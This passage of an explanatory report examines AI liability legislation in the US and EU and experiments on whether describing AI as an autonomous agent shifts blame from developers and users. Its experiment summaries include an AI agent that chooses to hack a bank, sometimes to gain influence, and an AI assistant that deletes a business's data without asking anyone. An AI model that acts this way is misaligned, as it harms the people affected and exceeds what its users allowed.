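Lawmakers and lawyers disagreed about how much AB 316 would do. The final staff analysis, the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls it "largely preemptive" because nobody had tested the defence in court. A law firm's note on JD Supra, *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, says some developers had tried to use the argument. Both could be true, since a company can raise an argument without a judge ruling on it. CITED, a technology-policy group that supported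 the bill, said it would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove. But the Senate's budget committee thought removing a defence might help plaintiffs win and encourage more of them to sue.

The statute's clearest effect is that a defendant in California can no longer call the AI's decision an intervening cause. But an intervening event normally breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable, and the statute lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability, so a company can still offer much the same evidence. The staff's final bill analysis is confusing on this point because it keeps an older sentence saying that the bill seeks to foreclose the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", although the September amendment protects evidence of that kind. A judge would give the text of the law more weight than the analysis.

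AB 316 therefore mostly restated the law. In the worked example of expected damages, describing the system as an agent saved the company $3 million by making the system's behaviour look unforeseeable, and the company would keep most of that saving under the statute. The statute does stop defendants from simply blaming the machine, which spares plaintiffs the cost of contesting that defence. LASST's suit against OpenAI, the first to rely on the section, may show how judges interpret it.

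### "Regulate use, not development"

Companies tend to ask lawmakers to focus on the people who use AI, which treats AI as a tool. They have rarely, if ever, asked for permission to blame the AI itself. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, campaigns under the slogan "regulate use, not development". Google similarly argued in its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan that a model's developer can often see little or nothing of how customers use it, and that deployers are better placed to manage the risks of that use.

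The argument is reasonable for many harms. A general-purpose model can draft a love letter or a fraudulent invoice, and the person who sends the invoice knows far more about the fraud than the developer does. Laws against fraud also apply whatever software the criminal used. But the argument is weaker for agents, and it fails for accidents during development. The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own test, with no outside user, so a law that governed only use might not have covered it.

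OpenAI has described its systems to lawmakers in several ways. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes, according to a document that Time magazine published the next year. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models. When Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, suggested letting injured people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they couldn't already do so.

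Altman also said at that hearing that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI. In 2025 OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit. A company can think a law unsuitable and still use it while it is in force without strictly contradicting itself, but a senator who relied on the testimony might reasonably feel misled.

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Such reports can't establish what a company wanted, because American law requires them to name the issues and bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took. Submissions and testimony are better evidence of a company's position, though trade groups often speak for companies that would prefer not to oppose a popular bill themselves.

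### Bills that would shield developers

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report on harm caused by AI agents, describes liability as a stick and immunity as a carrot. In principle, a company that does not fear lawsuits can be more open about its practices, so a government could offer legal protection in exchange for audits and disclosure.

The RISE Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, followed this approach. It would protect developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used their AI to serve a client, provided that the developer published technical information about the system. NBC News reported that it would not cover self-driving vehicles or protect developers who acted recklessly. Lummis's office argued that existing rules expose developers to unlimited risk "even when trained professionals are using these tools".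 A doctor can judge a diagnosis better than a patient can, but she cannot inspect the model's training. If she used the AI carefully and it still led to harm, her patient might have nobody to sue under this bill.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, was much broader. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises it as protecting developers from liability for "critical harms". Fortune (2026) explains that these are events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, including through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would have to publish reports on safety, security and transparency, and would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

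OpenAI backed SB 3444. According to a WIRED article quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), the company had until then mostly opposed bills that would make AI laboratories liable, and policy experts thought this bill was more extreme than any it had supported before. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state policy called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". PPC Land reported that the bill was still in a Senate committee in April, and one advocate gave it little chance of passing.

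The shield would have covered ordinary negligence, but only in the largest disasters. Families could sue a careless developer whose model killed 99 people, but might not be able to if it killed 100. The bill also gave developers a new reason to say they had not foreseen a disaster. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a company that did not foresee the disaster was not reckless. However, the safety reports required for the protection could also be used to prove that the company had known of the danger.

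### Bills that would make developers pay

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, takes the opposite approach. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. In a Senate Judiciary Committee press release, Hawley asked why parents could sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of an AI system. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the possible claims, which include defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Deployers would also be liable if they substantially altered or misused a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The Act would apply to harm that occurred before it passed if the lawsuit began afterwards.

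Companies have resisted in court having their AI systems legally classed as products, as Character Technologies did in the Garcia case. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against dangers from advanced AI, says developers routinely argue that state product-liability laws do not apply to them. It has drafted a template for a state bill that would class the most powerful models as products, and another that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting. It also says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the underlying model. The indemnities in OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's business terms support that claim.

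All the federal bills were still proposals in the summer of 2026. Axios noted that the main AI law Congress had enacted by August was about intimate images published without consent.

### Europe: one directive withdrawn, another about to apply

The European Union planned two liability laws for AI but dropped one, the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission had proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, a court could presume that the breach had caused the AI's behavior. This would have helped people who could prove carelessness but could not explain how the model worked.

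In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Technology trade groups had argued that the EU's AI Act and new product-liability rules made the directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West" approach that benefited only large technology companies. Lobbying may have contributed to the withdrawal, but several national governments also doubted that they needed the directive, so it is hard to say how much difference the companies made.

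The surviving law is the Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet, so the American argument that a chatbot is a service would be far less useful to a European defendant. The directive also treats an AI system's developer as a manufacturer, and liability under it is strict.

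Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must also consider how its ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. In Matthias's example of the robot pet that learned to gallop and injured a child, the manufacturer could not escape liability by saying that the robot had taught itself. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that appear after sale if they come from software or updates it controls. American law is less suited to such products because continuous learning complicates the idea of a fixed design, as the UIC Law Library article explains.

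Three rules make proof easier:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

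In most member states, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is what the most advanced research could have revealed, not what the company expected. A developer would struggle to use this defence for a problem such as reward hacking, which researchers have documented for years.

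The directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. It would not help the furniture shop recover its customer records, and it would not have covered Hugging Face, which is a company. The withdrawn directive could have helped with some of these claims, which now depend on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

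### Federal pre-emption of state laws

AI companies have also asked Washington to override state laws. OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan proposed that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government get relief from state rules on the security of advanced models. The companies' best argument is that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for small firms. Opponents reply that Congress has passed very little to replace the state laws it would override.

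The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Two Democratic senators, Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz, proposed a bill to reverse the order. Murphy said Trump issued it to protect his "billionaire buddies in the AI industry" (Office of Senator Chris Murphy).

Later drafts offered the states something in exchange for pre-emption. Mollenkamp reported that the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have to publish safety plans, follow them and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explained that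 another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and expose them to negligence and strict liability claims. Stone noted in a summary that this draft also let states pass stronger protections, which might undo much of the pre-emption.

Which state laws survived would depend on whether they regulated AI development or use. Presumably, a state could still punish someone who used AI for fraud but would lose its power over the company that trained the model. AB 316 applies to both developers and users, so companies and plaintiffs would probably dispute whether such a federal law overrode part of it.

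In September 2026, Senate leaders tried to combine the two ideas. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes talks about making companies responsible for designing safe products. Under one version, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Trump suggested that the government's existing powers were enough, according to the Chinese report *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

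### The push for civil and criminal liability

On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He said that agents are "a product" and that the people who make one recklessly should answer for the damage. He also mocked AI executives for announcing that their product is out of control and then adding, in his paraphrase, "But we're not responsible for it" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

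Hawley and Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described a plan to punish reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), described stricter terms for developers, who would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, a low threshold for a crime. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

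Under these terms, a developer would gain little by saying that an agent surprised it. The large laboratories measure their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it and would have to defend their safeguards instead. Current law is much more favorable to them because the CFAA requires intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

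Other proposals would go further. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks. In October the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the Great American AI Act, published a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

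OpenAI gave senators no clear answer on liability. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify, which the company said had arrived only the previous Friday. A spokesperson told Roll Call that OpenAI had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress and supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Such legislation could include liability, but it could equally combine testing rules with protection from lawsuits. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a White House commitment under which every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral obligation does not give anyone a right to compensation.

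| Proposal | Effect on developers' liability | Description of AI |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, 2025 | Protects them when professionals use the AI | A tool in expert hands |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Creates federal product-liability claims | A product |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Protects them in mass disasters unless reckless | A possible source of catastrophe |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for inadequate safeguards against hacking | An agent that acts, and a product someone made |
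| CLAIM Act draft, 2026 | Liability even after reasonable care | An agent whose developer answers for it |

### Industry voices in favour of liability

Some people in or close to the industry want developers to be liable. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, both said that AI companies should bear some responsibility for harm their technology causes. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of *New York Times* reporting, includes their remarks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

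Sacks and Bessent present liability as an alternative to new rules. The economic case for this is respectable, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them and usually knows better than a regulator how to do so. But some who hold this position would face little liability themselves. Nvidia, for example, sells chips and is unlikely to be the main defendant when someone else's agent breaks into a server. Existing law also deters less than the argument requires. The lawyers 정 cites expect negligence cases to depend on foreseeability, the issue on which describing a system as unpredictable helps a developer most.

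California's SB 1047, debated in 2024, would have required developers of powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic asked legislators to drop much of the enforcement before any harm and rely more on a form of liability, with penalties after harm occurred. The quality of a company's safety plan would count as evidence of whether it had taken care. These changes would have reduced the state's power over Anthropic in the short term, but they would also have let plaintiffs use a careless developer's plan against it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

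### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The laws also exclude animals, natural features and inanimate objects. No AI company appears to have needed such a law to stop it from using an AI system as a defendant. Utah's legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of lakes and rivers as about software, so the laws are weak evidence that companies had been seeking personhood for their models.

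Newer bills address responsibility directly. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or serving as company officers. It would also make the owner or user responsible for harm an AI does, and leave the developer liable if a defect caused it. The bill was written to stop people from blaming machines, but it could also help developers by making users responsible by default. For example, a shop whose AI assistant deleted a supplier's files would be responsible for the loss unless someone could prove a defect.

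In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that they could pay for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because it might let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament said it was unnecessary.

A ban on AI personhood could hurt victims, because it helps keep vicarious liability from applying to software. One remedy, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses, is to give AI agents legal duties. Courts might then hold companies liable for their agents as they hold employers liable for employees, even if the agents had no rights or money. Legislators could reach a similar result more simply by making companies liable for their agents' acts as if an employee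 had done them.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Critics make two opposite accusations about these campaigns. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened lawmakers into passing rules that would burden smaller competitors. Others think companies minimise the danger so that lawmakers will leave them alone. If Sacks is right, companies that issue warnings should also support proposals for strict rules. If the other critics are right, companies should become more reassuring as a costly bill gets closer to passing.

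Some evidence fits Sacks's view. Altman warned the Senate and proposed licences in the same testimony, and a licence would be easier for OpenAI to obtain than for a start-up. In September 2026, Hawley criticised AI companies for seeking an exemption from antitrust law. Companies that want to slow down together may need one, because agreements between competitors to limit production are often illegal, but the exemption could also protect their profits.

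Warnings can also harm the companies that make them, which is evidence against the idea that they are only a tactic. Plaintiffs quote executives' warnings to show that harm was foreseeable. AI-related shares fell around the world in September 2026 after leaders of several large companies called for slower development. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, said that "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His statement is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's because he had no obvious interest in helping Anthropic's lobbyists.

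Other evidence fits the charge that companies play down the danger. OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk, and it opposed SB 1047 a year after asking Congress to require licences. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta have long dismissed fears of catastrophe and opposed rules based on them. Anthropic has issued some of the industry's gravest warnings, but it also opposed the Illinois liability shield, which would have protected it.

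Neither accusation describes the whole industry, and both can be true of the same company. SB 3444 makes sense only if AI might kill more than a hundred people, so by supporting it OpenAI admitted the danger and asked not to be held liable for it. OpenAI's warnings have mostly been about future systems in general, while its reassurances have been about a particular model or bill. A sincere company could hold both views, since GPT-3 was far less capable than the systems Altman feared. But a legislator who hears only the general warning learns little about whether the current product is safe.

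## Experiments: does calling an AI an agent change whom people blame?

Describing an AI system as an autonomous agent can protect a company's reputation or reduce a jury's award only if ordinary people respond to the description. Critics expect that they will, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by giving people a short story about an accident, varying how it presents the AI, and asking who is to blame.

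People generally blame an AI more when it seems autonomous or human-like, but much of that blame shifts away from the user. The evidence that the company benefits is weak and depends on how researchers ask the question.

### Autonomy takes more blame off the user than off the developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants about an AI that hacks a bank. In one, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. In the first, the user ordered the AI to break into the accounts. In the second, he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose hacking. In the third, the AI also chose the goal because it inferred that money would increase its influence.

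Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The user's blame fell from about 87 to 50 when the AI chose the method, and the AI's rose from 47 to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference.

Another experiment, with 159 people, added the company that built the AI:

| Average blame (0–100) | User ordered the hack | AI chose to hack |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
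| AI | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

The AI's autonomy reduced the user's blame by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. It did not reduce the developer's blame, which rose slightly, though that rise could easily be chance.

However, the developer's conduct also differed between the two stories. In the first, the developer found during testing that the AI could plan attacks on banks and released it anyway. In the second, it failed to test the AI properly. Because both developers were careless, the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a careful developer whose system behaved unexpectedly, the case where agent framing should help the developer most.

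Participants thought the developer was less able to foresee the harm when the AI chose to hack (62 versus 81 out of 100). That belief could help a defendant in a negligence case. But participants did not blame the developer any less, perhaps because its ignorance was due to its own poor testing.

The story in which the AI chose to hack also tests tool framing. The developer expected users to watch the AI continuously, but the user left it unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Participants still gave him less than half as much blame as the developer. Companies whose terms tell users to review everything an agent does may find that the public still blames them more than the user, at least when the company has itself broken rules.

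Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI made the vague request and a man decided to hack the bank. He received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. An AI culprit can therefore reduce the blame placed on other people, but by less than a human culprit would.

An older experiment about art found a similar pattern. It was prompted by the 2018 sale, for $432,500, of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, which Christie's had advertised as "not the product of a human mind". Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave about 320 online workers a story that presented the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself. In some versions the picture sold well, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated everyone's responsibility and divided $400,000 in awards or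 fines among the humans.

When the AI was described as an artist in its own right, participants held the human artist who used it less responsible and the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm more responsible. Both differences were a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The differences in how much money participants assigned to each person were larger, at about 0.6 standard deviations for the artist and 0.5 for the technologist. The artist is comparable to an AI system's user and the technologist to its developer, so in this experiment describing the AI as an agent shifted blame towards the developer.

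The effect was much the same for awards and fines. A developer that presents its system as an independent creator may therefore get more of the credit for a success and more of the blame for a failure. That could still benefit a company that expects many more successes than failures. But Epstein and colleagues changed both what the AI did and how they described it, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

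### Does the wording matter by itself?

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues asked 718 Americans to read seven or eight pages of articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. The articles came in two versions that differed only in wording. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for several harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

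Human-like wording made little or no difference to the developer's rank. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so this result is some evidence against an effect rather than just a failure to find one.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the ranking may have been too crude to detect a change. A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI, which changed their views on other questions, such as whether AI is good for society, but not their ranking of the developer. Either opinions about responsibility are very stable or the ranking missed a change. Someone who moved a fifth of the blame from the company to the AI, but still put the company first, would have given the same answer. Second, the articles were about AI in general, whereas a company's statement after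 an accident describes that accident.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* also found little effect on blame. Its 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore judged people who had produced something harmful with a standard chatbot, with one trained on their own earlier writing, or without AI. The type of chatbot made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the user, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for using either chatbot than for using none, so using AI does not always reduce the blame a person receives. The experiment did not measure blame of the developer.

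### Human traits and the company's share of the blame

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides the best evidence that giving an AI human traits helps the company. In one experiment, 101 people read about a video app whose AI showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. About half read about an AI called Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. The rest read about an ordinary algorithm. Participants then divided the responsibility among five parties by percentage.

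The company's share was 29.5 per cent with the ordinary algorithm and 23.2 per cent with Tony, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The table shows how the average shares would divide a hypothetical loss of $1 million.

| Party | Ordinary algorithm | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | $58,000 | $102,000 |
| The company | $295,000 | $232,000 |
| The company's AI management team | $310,000 | $301,000 |
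| The programmer | $225,000 | $254,000 |
| The government | $112,000 | $111,000 |

The company's own share falls by $63,000, or about a fifth. But a company normally pays for its employees' mistakes as well. If the programmer was an employee, the combined bill for the company, its management team and the programmer falls only from $830,000 to $787,000.

The AI can't pay its share either. If a court divided that share among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, the company's side would owe about $882,000 with the ordinary algorithm and $877,000 with Tony, so nearly all of the saving would disappear. The remaining effect in Joo's result is mostly a shift of blame within the company, from the organisation to the programmer.

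The result is also statistically fragile. Joo used a one-sided test, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. The result just passed the usual threshold, and would have missed it on the more common two-sided test.

A second experiment by Joo, with 163 people, suggests the opposite. Participants rated each party separately on a scale from 1 to 7, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. Giving the AI a name, an age and hobbies raised its average blame rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, though this increase could be due to chance. Joo advises caution because the results depend so much on how participants record their blame.

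Each format resembles a way people assign blame in real life. Jurors who divide fault between the parties also have to make the shares add up to 100 per cent, although an AI can't be one of the parties. Newspaper readers have no such limit and can be angry with the AI and its maker at the same time. Human-like descriptions should therefore benefit a company less in public opinion than the first experiment suggests.

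Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied how people reacted to real conversations they had taken part in. The participants were 113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. Each exchanged messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and made the conversation succeed or fail. Some used an ordinary messaging app, and others used Google Allo, which suggested AI-written replies. When a conversation with AI suggestions failed, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to their partner.

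The paper's title reverses Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine. The AI reduced the blame on the other person in the conversation, but the experiment does not show that it reduced the blame on Google. The experiment is better evidence that a deployer's employee could avoid blame by using an AI than that the AI's developer could.

These experiments grew out of research on robots. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes one study in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. In another, people gave more of the credit or blame to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not affected the result.

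### An algorithm's error compared with an employee's

A company can also gain by blaming a mistake on software instead of an employee. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) tested this in eight experiments on harm caused by brands, reported in *When Algorithms Fail*. Consumers reacted less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a person's. They saw the algorithm as less capable of thinking and acting for itself, and therefore less responsible for the harm.

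The advantage shrank when the algorithm seemed more human. Consumers reacted more harshly to the brand if the algorithm had human features, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task. A modern chatbot has all of these characteristics. On this evidence, a company would do better to describe its system as plain software than as an agent with a mind. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that companies did better after a crisis when they publicised technological rather than human supervision of the algorithm.

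Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. Across eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They were also less likely to hold the organisation responsible or find it legally liable, because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. This would favour an employer that uses screening software like Workday's, although a judge may be less lenient than the public. The result also suggests that a company would lose some of this benefit if it described its software as having motives.

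The experiments on human traits make different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, like Bigman and colleagues, compare software with an employee, and a company is better off with software because people see no bad intention in it. Carro and Lagnado compare an obedient AI with an independent one, and independence mainly benefits the user, who no longer made the decision. Joo compares a plain AI with a human-like one, and the company gains only when participants must divide a fixed amount of blame, so that any blame given to the AI is taken from someone else.

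The company's conduct probably matters too. In Joo's video story, the company had complied with government policy, while Carro and Lagnado's developer had skipped tests or ignored their results. A blameless company has more to gain from another plausible culprit than one known to have been careless. That would explain the difference between the two results, but neither study varied the company's carelessness while holding everything else constant.

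These findings are hard to apply to companies that sell AI. If consumers forgive software more readily than people, Amazon might have drawn less blame for its cloud outage by faulting its coding agent instead of an engineer's settings. But Amazon also sells that agent, and faulting it could hurt sales. A bank or an airline that only uses an algorithm does not have this problem.

### Mock jurors and money

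Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked what happens to the blame that people want to place on an AI. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four cases. In one, an AI deleted a business's data, much like the assistant in the furniture shop. The others involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan and a leaked manuscript.

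The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of them gave the AI some fault in at least one case, most often in the data-loss and manuscript cases, where the company had also contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". This juror saw no reason to blame the company separately.

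The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, so they had to divide the fault again. In the manuscript case, three of them had first divided it identically: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table shows where they put the AI's 15 per cent, and what the company would pay on a $100,000 loss if each defendant paid only its own share.

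| Juror | Victim | Company | User | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Moved it to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

The first and third jurors agreed about everything when they could assign part of the blame to the AI, but without that option they differ by $25,000. The third juror also cut the victim's total compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

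In 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Much of this shift came from simply scaling up everyone else's fault, as the second juror did. In 27 per cent of these answers, or about 7 per cent of all answers, blame moved away from the company by more than scaling alone would explain. The effect is therefore large in a few cases but small on average.

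Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how the stories described the AI, so they can't say whether describing it as an agent would have increased these numbers. Jurors who saw the AI systems in their own lives as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story. Joo asked the more relevant question of how human-like the AI in the story seemed, and found a clearer link with blame.

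People blame the AI more often in some other settings. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied reactions to manipulative chatbots. When a chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. Nobody had to pay anything, which may have made it easier to blame the model.

Joint and several liability could reduce the effect of these shifts. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault, so the company would have to pay the share of a user who had no money. Nguyen and colleagues propose the rule for careless deployers and users of generative AI. When they explained this and similar rules to jurors, only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay. The rule would not help when jurors move the AI's share to the victim.

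Studies of vehicle crashes have produced conflicting results about whether people blame machines or humans more. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and work by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. One difference is that in the work by Awad and colleagues, the human and the machine shared control of the same car, and a human who could have intervened is easy to blame.

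Blaming the car does not necessarily help its maker. Joo cites research in which people blamed manufacturers and governments more for a crash when the vehicle seemed more autonomous. But Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Gill in which people found it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to, because they held the car responsible. People may also judge who should pay differently from who is to blame. Nguyen and colleagues summarise a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

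The medical studies mostly concern the doctor. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had followed or rejected an AI's advice before a patient was harmed. Following the advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability when the AI had recommended standard care, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care gave no similar protection.

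Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had spotted it. A developer could use this result to argue that its tool worked and the doctor was at fault. Carro and Lagnado also cite a mental-health study in which people blamed an AI and a human about equally. None of these results shows what jurors would do if the developer itself were a defendant and called its system autonomous.

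### Ratings, verdicts and purchases

In most of these experiments, the story presents the AI's autonomy as a fact. Carro and Lagnado's participants, for example, read that "investigations confirmed" what the AI had done. In real life the claim often comes from the company, and the public may dismiss it as an excuse because the company benefits. But companies can repeat a description for years, and Hou and colleagues accept that gradual exposure might have effects that one reading does not.

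The mock jurors mostly read a paragraph or two, while real jurors hear witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. No opposing lawyer showed the mock jurors the company's earlier warnings about its system. In experiments, autonomy usually takes blame off the user. The Florida jury in the Tesla case put most of the fault on the driver, but a single verdict about a driver who was pressing the accelerator can't refute those results.

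The participants were mainly British and American volunteers on survey websites, who may be more comfortable with technology than most jurors or customers. Their ratings also had no consequences for them. A person who gives a company 6 out of 7 for blame may keep using its chatbot because it is convenient or because an employer has paid for it. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi included two experiments in which participants' choices had real consequences, which makes their results somewhat better evidence about purchases. But they studied brands that used algorithms, whereas a customer deciding whether to renew a subscription to an AI agent has to consider whether the agent will repeat its mistake.

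## Safety accountability: how a description affects reporting, investigation and repair

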